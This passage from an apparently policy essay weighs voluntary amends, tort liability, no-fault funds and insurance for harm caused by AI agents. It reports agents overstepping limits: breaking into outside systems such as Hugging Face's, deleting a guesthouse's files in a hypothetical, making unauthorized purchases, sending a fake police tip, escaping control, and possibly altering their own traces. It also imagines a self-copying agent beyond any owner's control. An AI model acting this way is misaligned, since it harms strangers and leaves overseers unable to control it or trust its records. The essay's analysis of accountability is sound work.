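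People who don't know that an agent was involved won't use a contact point. American military units must report signs of civilian casualties to the assessment cell even if nobody has complained. An agent deployer could likewise require its engineers and security staff to report signs of harm to outsiders, and could then contact those people itself. If the deployer has only a user ID, as in the Melbourne gym case, it could ask the operator of the affected system to pass on a message.

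Next, junior staff could quickly approve a small first payment to cover urgent costs while the company investigates the rest of the claim. The 90-day norm would need adjusting, since the victim of an agent may not discover the loss for months. Counting from the day the company learns of the harm would be fairer. A public offer of quick payment would attract invented claims, but the company could check many of them against its traces in minutes.

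For most harm caused by agents, the deployer should repair the damage before offering money, whereas militaries put money first. It could have a deleted file restored, or pay for computing time that an agent used in someone else's account. It should still first ask the person harmed what they want, because someone whose private data an agent copied may care more about who has seen it than about a payment.

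The recipient should also keep the right to sue. The Foreign Claims Act is a poor model here because its payments settle the claim. Someone who has just learned that an agent was in their account has not seen the traces and cannot know the full loss, so asking them to give up that right in return for an early payment would be unfair. The interim rules for ex gratia payments contain no such condition. A company worried about paying twice could ask a court to deduct the first payment from any later award.

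This procedure assumes that the deployer is an organisation. Andrew Bird, who was using an agent to book exercise classes, could not realistically have run a contact point for claims. The developer of the model or the supplier of the agent software would probably have to run it for people like him, and it is less obvious why either should pay for what a user's agent did.

### How far the comparison with war holds

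Murphy and colleagues wrote about death and serious injury, while most of the known harm from AI agents is financial or digital. Bird moved up the gym's waiting list because his agent cancelled a stranger's place without that person's consent, so the stranger had a fair complaint even though the loss was tiny. The loss may look more like missing out on a college place, for which nobody owes anything, but the successful student wins under rules that apply to every applicant.

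Lower stakes change what good amends look like. People don't expect a ceremony for a deleted file. Some bereaved families were offended at being offered money, but people are unlikely to react that way to an offer to cover a computing bill. Many digital losses are also reversible, so a deployer can often repair the damage where a military could only express regret. The exceptions are mostly losses of secrecy, such as the leaked test solutions in the Hugging Face case.

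Another difference is the evidence, which mostly favours the victims of agents. The Pentagon adopted its "more likely than not" standard partly because information from military operations is often missing or incomplete. An agent trace may show the exact command that caused the damage, so the deployer has less excuse for asking a stranger to prove what happened. But a trace helps only if the agent has not altered it and the deployer connects it with a victim, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

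The most serious objection is that voluntary payments may be unnecessary because people can sue companies. By contrast, civilians in war usually can't go to court, and for many of them voluntary amends are the only redress. The easy reply is that lawsuits do little for people with small losses or for victims of unforeseeable harm.

But the possibility of a lawsuit also makes it riskier to acknowledge harm. The Pentagon can say that it killed someone with little fear that the family will use the statement in court. A company that writes "our agent deleted your files" has given the recipient evidence. The recipient would still have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, but under strict liability the company would have conceded much of the claim. Its lawyers may well advise it to stay silent.

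Hospitals face the same risk, but some explain injuries to patients anyway. Murphy and colleagues describe American programmes in which a hospital promptly investigates an injury and tells the patient what it found. If the hospital made an error, it opens settlement talks. If it finds no error, it gives its reasons and defends itself against any claim. They also cite research in which injured people were more likely to file claims when nobody gave them an explanation, so silence has legal risks too. These programmes are good evidence that an organisation can explain harm while people are free to sue it, but weaker evidence for paying without a finding of fault, because the hospitals open settlement talks only when they find an error.

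Companies also hope to profit from their agents, which strengthens the case that they owe something. Murphy and colleagues discuss *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, an American case of 1910. A captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm to protect the people and cargo on board. The law allowed this, but the storm drove the ship against the dock, and the shipowners had to pay for the damage. They had avoided a loss at the dock owner's expense. A company that earns money from agents and leaves strangers to bear the damage is in a similar position.

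The argument from one-sided risk may weaken as agents spread, because people who run their own agents expose others to the same kind of harm. The argument from profit does not depend on who else runs agents, but it supports required payment, not just voluntary amends. The shipowners had to pay for the damage they caused, while a company making amends chooses whether to pay and how much. If a company owes compensation because it profits from the activity that caused the harm, it is hard to see why it should have that choice.

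## The case for liability that courts can enforce

An organisation that pays voluntarily can choose whom to pay. In 2019, for example, the United States paid Afghans but no Syrians. OpenAI was also free to ignore Hugging Face's request for computing power. Supporters of enforceable liability want compensation to be a right, so that a victim who meets the legal conditions gets paid even if the payer has nothing to gain from the victim's goodwill.

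The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has developed this position as it applies to war in a series of articles on what she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation.

### War torts

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous weapon that patrols a stretch of sea, torpedoes anything it identifies as an enemy warship, and sinks a cruise ship. A war crime requires someone to have acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly, and perhaps nobody did. The weapon selected the target itself, and it may be too complex for its programmers or commander to have predicted that selection.

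Crootof prefers to handle such accidents through tort law rather than stretch criminal law to cover them. Criminal law works by forbidding conduct, but she expects states to keep using these weapons because they are effective and may sometimes be more humane than soldiers. Tort law is better suited to activities that are valuable but dangerous. It took its modern form when Industrial Revolution machines began accidentally injuring large numbers of strangers.

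Crootof's 2016 article defines a war tort as a serious violation of the laws of war for which a state must pay, even if no individual is guilty. Crootof would make states strictly liable for the autonomous weapons they field, because a victim could almost never prove who had been careless or that the carelessness caused the harm, and because only the state can reduce the risk. A state could still defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

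That proposal left out civilians whom a state harms without breaking the law. In a second article titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes making states pay for harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. Crootof argues that this would compensate more victims and give states a reason to harm fewer civilians.

Crootof thinks states might accept liability because they object to blame more than to payment. In 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its semi-autonomous combat system had labelled the plane a fighter jet, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. The United States offered compensation soon afterwards and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it never admitted fault.

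The case suggests that a government will pay more readily when payment carries no accusation. It is weaker evidence that governments would accept a binding duty, because the United States contested the court's jurisdiction and settled eight years after the attack. The families also had a government to bring the case for them. For victims without such help, Crootof proposes appointing independent "International Representative Plaintiffs", who would sue states on their behalf much as prosecutors bring criminal cases. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares the forums that could hear such claims, including international tribunals, claims commissions and domestic courts.

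### How a duty to pay would change conduct

In *Avoid or compensate*, Ronen examines how a duty to pay for lawful harm would affect the way armies fight. Existing law resembles a negligence rule. An attacker must take feasible precautions and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If it meets that standard, the victims bear their own losses. Ronen calls the alternative "quasi-strict" liability because the attacker would have to pay even for a lawful attack.

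The effect on how armies behave matters a great deal, because money cannot restore a life or a limb. A duty to pay compensation would be worth having just for leading armies to injure fewer civilians, but the compensation might not justify the added risk if the duty put civilians in more danger.

Negligence rules and strict liability both encourage care, but the economic argument for strict liability is that it also makes a company consider whether an activity is worth doing at all. Suppose each task an AI agent performs earns its deployer $3 and causes an average of $5 in damage to strangers, even with every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, the deployer takes the precautions, owes nothing and keeps earning $3 a task. Under strict liability, it must cover the damage and loses $2 a task, so it stops or finds a safer method.

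That pressure is less clearly good in war. Fewer attacks would usually mean fewer dead civilians, but a state might also hold back from defending itself or stopping a massacre. Ronen examines this disincentive, along with the difficulties of applying the rule to armed groups and of preserving the distinction between legal and illegal attacks. If a state pays the same for both, no one can tell from the payment whether the attack was legal. Crootof replies that criminal law would continue alongside war torts, as it does alongside ordinary torts. Ronen concludes that even if the moral case for victims justifies strict liability, the obligation and the means of enforcing it need adjustment.

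Abraham (2019), in *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs*, rejects liability for lawful harm on principle. Tort law corrects wrongs, and on Abraham's view a loss caused within the laws of war is not a wrong. Abraham compares it to the loss a café suffers when a new restaurant nearby draws away its customers, for which the restaurant's owner owes nothing. If a state breaks the laws of war, however, Abraham wants victims to sue in ordinary domestic courts, because an ex gratia payment may cover part of a loss but cannot correct a wrong.

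Abraham's café example helps companies that run AI agents less than it first appears to. The restaurant owner owes nothing partly because they neither used nor damaged the café. An agent that enters a stranger's account or deletes their files has used the stranger's property, damaged it, or both. The military reasons for tolerating such losses also rarely apply, because deployers rarely act to save lives. A careful deployer could still argue that it wronged nobody, but it would have to rely on the ordinary law of accidents.

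### One damaged server

Suppose a travel company deploys an agent to collect hotel prices, and an employee tells it to finish by morning. The agent finds a guesthouse's password online, logs in to its booking server and deletes files to make room for its own. The guesthouse spends $6,000 restoring the server and loses $10,000 in bookings. A laundry that washes the guesthouse's sheets loses $1,000 of work.

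In a negligence claim, the guesthouse would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. It might argue that the travel company, as the deployer, should have required human approval before the agent deleted files on an unfamiliar server. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If approvals cost $500 a year and prevent a one-in-twenty chance of a $16,000 loss, they save an expected $800, and leaving them out is careless. If the chance is one in a hundred, they save an expected $160, so leaving them out is reasonable and the guesthouse recovers nothing for the same loss.

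The guesthouse could try to show that the employee, who is the user, gave a careless instruction, for example because the employee knew the agent had broken into servers before. An employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work, so the guesthouse could then claim against the travel company. A similar claim against an individual user like Andrew Bird would not give the guesthouse a richer defendant to claim against.

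To win a claim against the developer, the guesthouse would have to show carelessness in training, testing or safeguards. Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that developers should usually bear final responsibility, because they are best able to prevent the harm and can spread its cost through their prices, but that users should answer for risks they understood. The claim would be hard to prove. Even an excellent model makes mistakes, so it may be unclear whether better development would have prevented this one.

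Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. When a doctor's carelessness may have deprived a patient of the chance of recovery, some courts award a share of the loss equal to the probability that the carelessness caused it. If better safeguards would have prevented 40 percent of such deletions, the guesthouse would receive 40 percent of its $16,000 loss, or $6,400. The rule would help when causation is doubtful, but the guesthouse would still have to prove carelessness and find an expert to estimate the percentage.

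Under strict liability, the guesthouse would need to prove only that the agent caused its loss and that the rule covered the defendant. But courts generally reserve strict liability for a few categories, such as abnormally dangerous activities. Crootof can call an autonomous weapon ultra-hazardous because its makers designed it to kill. Collecting hotel prices is much less likely to qualify. Testing hundreds of agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards removed, is a stronger candidate.

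Product liability can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, but in the United States this applies mainly to manufacturing defects, where an individual item is made incorrectly. Herbosch notes that courts would usually treat an AI system's harmful output as a design defect and ask whether the developer could reasonably have made the system safer. The claimant would then have to prove something close to negligence. Herbosch would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would give the guesthouse an easier claim against the developer if it could trace the deletion to the data. A developer must also warn users of a product's dangers, but a warning to the travel company gives the guesthouse no chance to protect itself. The travel company probably doesn't count as the product's maker unless it modified or sold the agent.

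### Losses that courts may not count

A claim may fail because of the type of loss, even when the defendant was clearly careless. Common-law courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. They worry that a single accident could otherwise lead to an unlimited number of claims. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers, but suffered no property damage, when a huge gas leak drove residents from a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

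The laundry would very likely lose for the same reason. The guesthouse has a stronger case if deleting its files counts as property damage, because it can then claim for the lost bookings as well as the repairs. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for such purposes. If the agent had only copied the files, the guesthouse would still have paid to investigate and change its passwords, but it would have no property damage to connect those costs to. The same may be true of much of what Hugging Face spent in July.

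Hacking law can avoid the problem. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue for the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion if their losses reach $5,000 in a year or the case meets another of the Act's conditions. But the Act was written for human intruders and requires intent.

### The law in California and Europe

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The travel company could not use that defense, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that something else caused it, or that the guesthouse was partly to blame for exposing its password. The law does not change the claimant's burden of proof.

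The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and they presume a defect if it does not. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

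The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss, and only human beings can claim. A guesthouse in Portugal therefore could not claim for the wiped booking files, but a guest who lost holiday photographs on the same server could claim if the agent was defective. The directive may also not cover agents that a company runs only in its own tests, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

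A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these gaps. It covered fault-based claims, including those brought by businesses. A court could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, so the claimant would not have had to reconstruct what happened inside the system. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The guesthouse would have to rely on national negligence law, with whatever help that law gives on evidence.

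### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts cited in the same report doubt that existing law achieves this. One of them, law professor Gabriel Weil, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

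If that is right, a policy of relying on lawsuits needs legislation to work. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

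The test for developers is close to negligence and is easier for a claimant to meet than the test for operators. OpenAI would have had difficulty denying that it knew its agents could hack, since it was measuring their ability to do so. The guesthouse would find it harder to hold the travel company liable, because the company probably had no idea what the agent would do. The bill deals with hacking, so it might not cover harm an agent causes through access it legitimately has.

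Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. By Stanciuc's account, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Of these proposals, this is the closest to what Crootof wants from states. The guesthouse would not have to argue about what good development looks like, but someone would still have to show that the agent did the damage.

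Neither proposal fits well with the administration's wish to avoid new rules. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's main theory is that the company's practices are a public nuisance because they endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. Governments once used public nuisance law mainly against problems like blocked roads and foul smells. It suits a danger spread across many people because the state does not have to prove each person's loss. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading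 people about its safeguards.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a court agreed, that would weaken the argument that nobody is at fault for harm by agents because nobody could have predicted it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That would be far more episodes than the handful of publicly known victims suggests, though not every episode necessarily harmed an outsider.

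OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic found intrusions by its own agents, but that is a better reason to sue more companies than to leave victims without a remedy.

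Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The title of the complaint does not mention damages, and penalties normally go to public funds. A court can order restitution in some consumer cases, but restitution usually means returning money the defendant took, and OpenAI took none from Hugging Face or the Modal customer. So the suit could succeed completely without anyone harmed in July being paid.

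Abatement, the removal of the nuisance, might help them indirectly. Californian cities and counties used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. The money was for removing the hazard, chiefly from homes, not for compensating children the paint had poisoned. A similar order could make OpenAI pay for better defences for outside systems, which is roughly what Delangue asked for. Hugging Face could also bring its own claim, because California lets private parties sue over a public nuisance that has injured them in a special way. Anything the state proves in court might make that easier.

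### What stands between a victim and a judgment

Cost would stop many claims. The guesthouse lost $16,000, and a contested case with expert witnesses could easily cost more. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Small claims courts are cheaper, but California's limits claims to $12,500 for individuals and $6,250 for most businesses. A loss as small as the one in Melbourne would probably not justify the time it takes to go even to a small claims court.

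Grouping claims can help. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a 2025 bill under which individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general could sue over harm from AI systems. A class action works well when one fault injures thousands of people in the same way, but less well when an agent deletes a database in one place and runs up a computing bill in another. A public official can take on such scattered cases, as Crootof's representative plaintiffs would, but the official's choice of victims to represent brings back some of the discretion that made voluntary payment unsatisfactory.

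Delay is just as serious for a small business that needs its server this week. California filed its case quickly, about four months after the attack, but filing is only the first step. Compensation that arrives several years later does not help the business pay for repairs now, and a defendant with more money can afford to wait.

The defendant also holds most of the evidence. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) shows that the state was using its power to demand documents by late September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". This is the state's account, and OpenAI disputes the suggestion that it has not cooperated. But if a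 state with subpoena powers has to fight for the records, a guesthouse would be in a much worse position, because it could demand the agent traces only after suing and might not know enough to sue.

Courts can partly make up for missing evidence. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, they can infer carelessness from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it. They could also follow the European directive and presume the missing facts against a company that withholds its traces. Neither approach helps a victim who never learns that an agent was involved.

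Liability may even make that ignorance more common, because it can discourage companies from looking for harm as well as from admitting it. Searching old logs, as Anthropic did, may turn up several claimants, and the more reliably courts award damages, the more a company can save by not looking. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm. Stanciuc quotes its warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" but mentions no penalty. Hiding harm would have to cost a company more than admitting it to change this incentive, and that is hard to arrange without a legal duty to report.

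A successful claimant also needs a defendant who can pay. OpenAI could afford to compensate the Modal customer many times over, but an individual whose agent wipes a hospital supplier's database could not. Making the developer liable as well would help, unless the agent runs on a model that someone downloaded from a small or foreign developer. Compulsory insurance for deployers could cover some of those losses.

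## The case for no-fault funds and insurance

Supporters of no-fault compensation want victims such as the guesthouse to be paid before anyone argues about blame. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for applying this idea to AI agents because several companies usually contribute to an agent, outsiders can't easily examine their design choices, and agents can cause harm even when the safeguards look good. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against unauthorized purchases. A no-fault fund could pay for such a loss without deciding whether OpenAI had designed the safeguards carelessly.

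### How a fund would pay the guesthouse

The money could come from a levy on developers, perhaps a fraction of a cent for each task their models perform. A levy would be cheap to collect from a few large companies, but it would miss models that people download and run on their own machines. It would also have to be compulsory. Haykel warns that if joining is optional, developers with the safest agents may stay out to avoid subsidising the rest, which would raise contributions for everyone left. Nobody yet has enough data on agent harm to set the rate with confidence, so Haykel suggests a federal programme for reporting incidents.

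The guesthouse would have to show that it suffered a loss the fund covers and that an agent caused it. To show that an agent was the cause, it would still need its own logs or the deployer's agent trace. A legislature could give the fund's staff the power to demand traces, so the guesthouse would not have to sue for them.

Fixed awards are quick to decide but often too low or too high. If the fund paid $5,000 for every wiped business server, the guesthouse would be $11,000 short, while a business with good backups might make a profit. Individual awards fit the loss better but need invoices, accounts and someone to check them. Haykel favours fixed awards for each category of harm and suggests starting with a pilot for agents that handle money, covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum size. This is a sensible start because a mistaken payment has an exact value and leaves a bank record.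 The pilot would mostly help the agents' own users, though, and many losses to strangers have no obvious price.

The fund could require the guesthouse to give up its right to sue, or it could take over the claim and pursue whoever was careless. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the oil industry finances, takes the second approach. It pays victims when the responsible company cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from that company.

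### Four decades of vaccine claims

The United States has run a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. Congress created the fund because it feared lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the market and cause shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains how it works. A tax of $0.75 on each dose pays for the awards. An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If a claimant's injury and its timing match the table, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it. Other claimants must prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. The programme pays a fixed $250,000 for a death, and injured people receive individual awards for medical costs, lost earnings and pain.

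By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 claims and paid half of them, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that helps run the programme. Among claims filed from 2006 to 2024, it paid 74 percent. Most of those payments were settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme therefore pays many people whose proof is uncertain. A fund that did the same for people harmed by AI agents would help them when part of an agent's trace is missing.

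The programme is slow even though it has removed the question of fault. The law sets a target of 240 days, but HRSA puts the average at two to three years. Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites an official 2014 study that found an average of five and a half years for claims filed since 1999, or about three and a half excluding the many autism claims. More than 3,400 claims were waiting in September 2025, and the law allows only eight special masters, the court officers who decide them. Claims about agents might go faster, because a complete trace can establish the cause of harm when medical records often can't.

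The programme pays claimants' lawyers, usually even when the claim fails. In the 2025 fiscal year, claimants received about $143 million and lawyers about $64 million. The lawyers' share was 31 percent of what the fund paid out, up from 9 percent ten years earlier. Fees in successful cases averaged roughly $44,000 per award, almost three times the guesthouse's loss. A fund for agent harm would need a much cheaper procedure for small claims, or it would pay more to lawyers than to victims.

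Claimants must generally go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000. After judgment, they can accept the result and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. They can also withdraw if 240 days pass without a decision. One lawyer withdrew about 320 cases, many of them for clients who wanted to sue Merck over its Gardasil vaccine and for whom the programme was a formality that delayed their lawsuits.

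Adding new products is also difficult, because the programme cannot pay for injuries from a vaccine until Congress extends the tax to it. Covid-19 vaccines are still not covered, and people who say those vaccines injured them had filed almost 11,000 claims with a separate scheme by March 2026. A fund that covered a fixed list of AI agents would go out of date much faster.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

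Vaccine manufacturers are protected from lawsuits in exchange for a fund that compensates injured people. Haykel examines two bills from 2025 that offered AI developers protection in exchange for information. California's SB 813 proposed that private organisations, licensed by the state's attorney general, audit developers that volunteered. Certified developers would gain a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. The developer would have to publish details of the system's training data, limits and known failures, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently.

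Liability gives developers a reason to hide problems. Immunity would weaken that incentive, so auditors might learn about a dangerous agent before it hurts anyone. Haykel doubts that the audits would be strict enough to justify the protection. Auditors would compete for developers' business and might be lenient to win it. Their methods could be obsolete within months, and the attorney general might not have the expertise to notice. Developers with the worst practices could choose not to take part. OpenAI itself had cleared Operator for limited release before the agent bought the eggs.

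Third parties face a more basic problem. Under SB 813 as Haykel describes it, the guesthouse could lose its claim against a certified developer and get nothing in return. It could not learn from published documents about training data whose agent had been on its server. Haykel suggests several ways to limit immunity, including a cap on damages and a rule that developers must also join a compensation fund. The most attractive option for third parties is to apply the immunity only to claims by the developer's contractual partners, who chose to use the agent and could negotiate over the risk. The guesthouse could then still sue.

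### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* keeps liability but shifts the job of pursuing it from the victim to the insurer. If an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself and injures a cyclist, the car's insurer must pay. The cyclist does not have to find a fault in the software or show that anyone was careless, although the insurer can pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame.

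If the car's owner did not install a safety-critical update, the insurer still has to pay the cyclist but may be able to recover the money from the owner. Once it has settled the amount, it can also claim from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as a manufacturer. If it recovers more than it paid, the cyclist gets the difference. An insurer has lawyers and a reason to investigate patterns across many crashes, so it is much better placed than an injured cyclist to pursue a claim against a car company.

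Insurers have had this duty to pay since 2021, but they have probably rarely had to act on it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the later act on authorising and regulating these vehicles in Britain to come fully into force only from late 2027.

The arrangement depends on conditions that exist for driving but not for agents. Drivers must have insurance, cars have number plates, and the government decides which vehicles count as automated. A comparable law for agents would have to require deployers to insure any agent able to change other people's systems, and give victims a way to find the insurer. It would also need a wider definition of harm. The British act covers death, injury and property damage, so a similar rule would not compensate the laundry that lost the guesthouse's business, and might not compensate the guesthouse if its files did not count as property.

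### What insurers will cover

A duty to insure works only if insurers will sell the cover. Until recently, many business policies covered harm involving AI by default because they did not mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". This began to change in January 2026, when the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Their definition of generative AI covers trained models that can create content or responses, including computer code, so it would probably include the models behind most agents.

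These exclusions apply to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. For example, an agent controlling a building's heating might burst a pipe and flood the shop next door. If the building owner's policy had the exclusion and the owner had no money, the shop could win its case and still go unpaid.

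After the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, most cyber insurers were clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) reports that Beazley, for example, introduced a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks in September. Cases without an attacker are harder because there may be no break-in of the kind the policy describes, as when a company gives an agent access to its network and the agent then exposes private data.

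Insurers expect more claims and closer questions about supervision. *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026) reported the expected rise in claims within days of OpenAI's admission. In *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* (Garlick, 2026), the lawyer Philip James predicts that insurers will tend to cover AI that a human oversees and be warier of fully autonomous agents. Claims Journal adds that some insurers are discussing exclusions for a failure in one model that causes losses at many companies at once, and for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed. Those exclusions would remove cover for some of the harm that is hardest to blame on anyone.

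Specialist cover exists but is narrow. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies against risks such as a model performing badly or inventing information. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that a September report by AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM sets out four types of AI loss, including harm to third parties from a faulty output, but does not say which policy would cover each.

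Little of this is no-fault compensation for strangers. Liability insurance normally pays only if the insured business is legally liable, which the victim still has to prove. Much cyber insurance covers the buyer's own losses. If the guesthouse had a cyber policy, its fastest payment might therefore come from that, and it would then bear the cost of damage by other people's agents through its premiums.

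### Agents with no traceable owner

California could sue OpenAI because the state knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server, pays the bills from its own cryptocurrency wallet and is no longer under anyone's control. Lopez says nobody has documented such a system, though existing technology would allow it. The same problem arises in a more ordinary way when an owner rents the server under a false name.

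In November 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project to help people trace agents to whoever runs them, roughly as domain records do for websites. It should help when an honest company's agent goes wrong, but people who want to avoid responsibility are unlikely to register.

Many countries have funds for people injured by uninsured drivers or by drivers who leave the scene. In Britain, motor insurers pay for the Motor Insurers' Bureau through a levy, so insured drivers ultimately bear the cost. A fund for harm caused by AI agents could work the same way once deployers were required to insure. Until then, a levy on developers could pay for it. Like the oil spill fund, it could pay victims first, then try to recover the money from the agent's owner if one was later identified.

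Victims would find it harder to prove what harmed them than road accident victims do. A cyclist with a broken leg can usually show that a vehicle hit them, but someone who loses a file can rarely show what deleted it. False claims would also be easier to make. Because of the risk of fraud, European Union law lets countries refuse most claims for property damage caused by unidentified vehicles, and most of the known harm from agents is to property and data. The fund could avoid disputes over whether an intruder was an AI by covering all hacking, but it would then need far more money.

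### Paying for carelessness

The main objection to pooled payment is that it weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose 100 deployers each cause $10,000 of harm a year and each pay $10,000 into a fund. One of them could spend $4,000 on human approvals and cut its harm to $2,000. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents $8,000 of harm. But all 100 deployers share the savings equally, so the deployer's own contribution falls by only $80, which gives it no financial reason to spend the $4,000.

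Premiums based on risk can fix this. If spending the $4,000 cut the deployer's premium from $10,000 to $2,000, the deployer would spend it. Insurers can also make deployers pay the first part of each loss themselves, and recover money from careless companies, as the British act allows. The vaccine fund does little of this, since it taxes safer vaccines at the same rate, but regulators test vaccines before anyone can sell them. Agents face no equivalent check in most uses.

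However, the premium has to follow the risk closely. An insurer that could not measure the benefit of approvals might offer a discount of only $3,000, and the deployer would again skip them. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and a new model can make those claims a poor guide within months. They also base prices on the claims they receive, so harm that nobody traces to an agent adds nothing to the premium. A deployer that tells strangers when its agents have harmed them could therefore pay more for insurance than one that does not.

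## Can an organisation be trusted to count the harm it causes? The military record

Voluntary amends depend on an organisation's own count of the harm it causes, whereas a court or a compensation fund can hear other witnesses and demand records. Western militaries have counted the civilians they harm since at least 2008, and outsiders have checked the results, so their record is a good test of how far to trust such counts. In the air war against Islamic State, the official count of civilian deaths was about a sixth of the main outside monitor's lowest estimate.

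### Tracking in Afghanistan

In 2008 NATO's force in Afghanistan set up a civilian casualty tracking cell to collect reports of harm from across the country in one place. A Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team later took over. *Geographic Combatant Command Procedures for Civilian Casualty Assessments* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team worked by 2020. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, produced the paper because Congress had required an independent assessment of how the Pentagon handles civilian harm.

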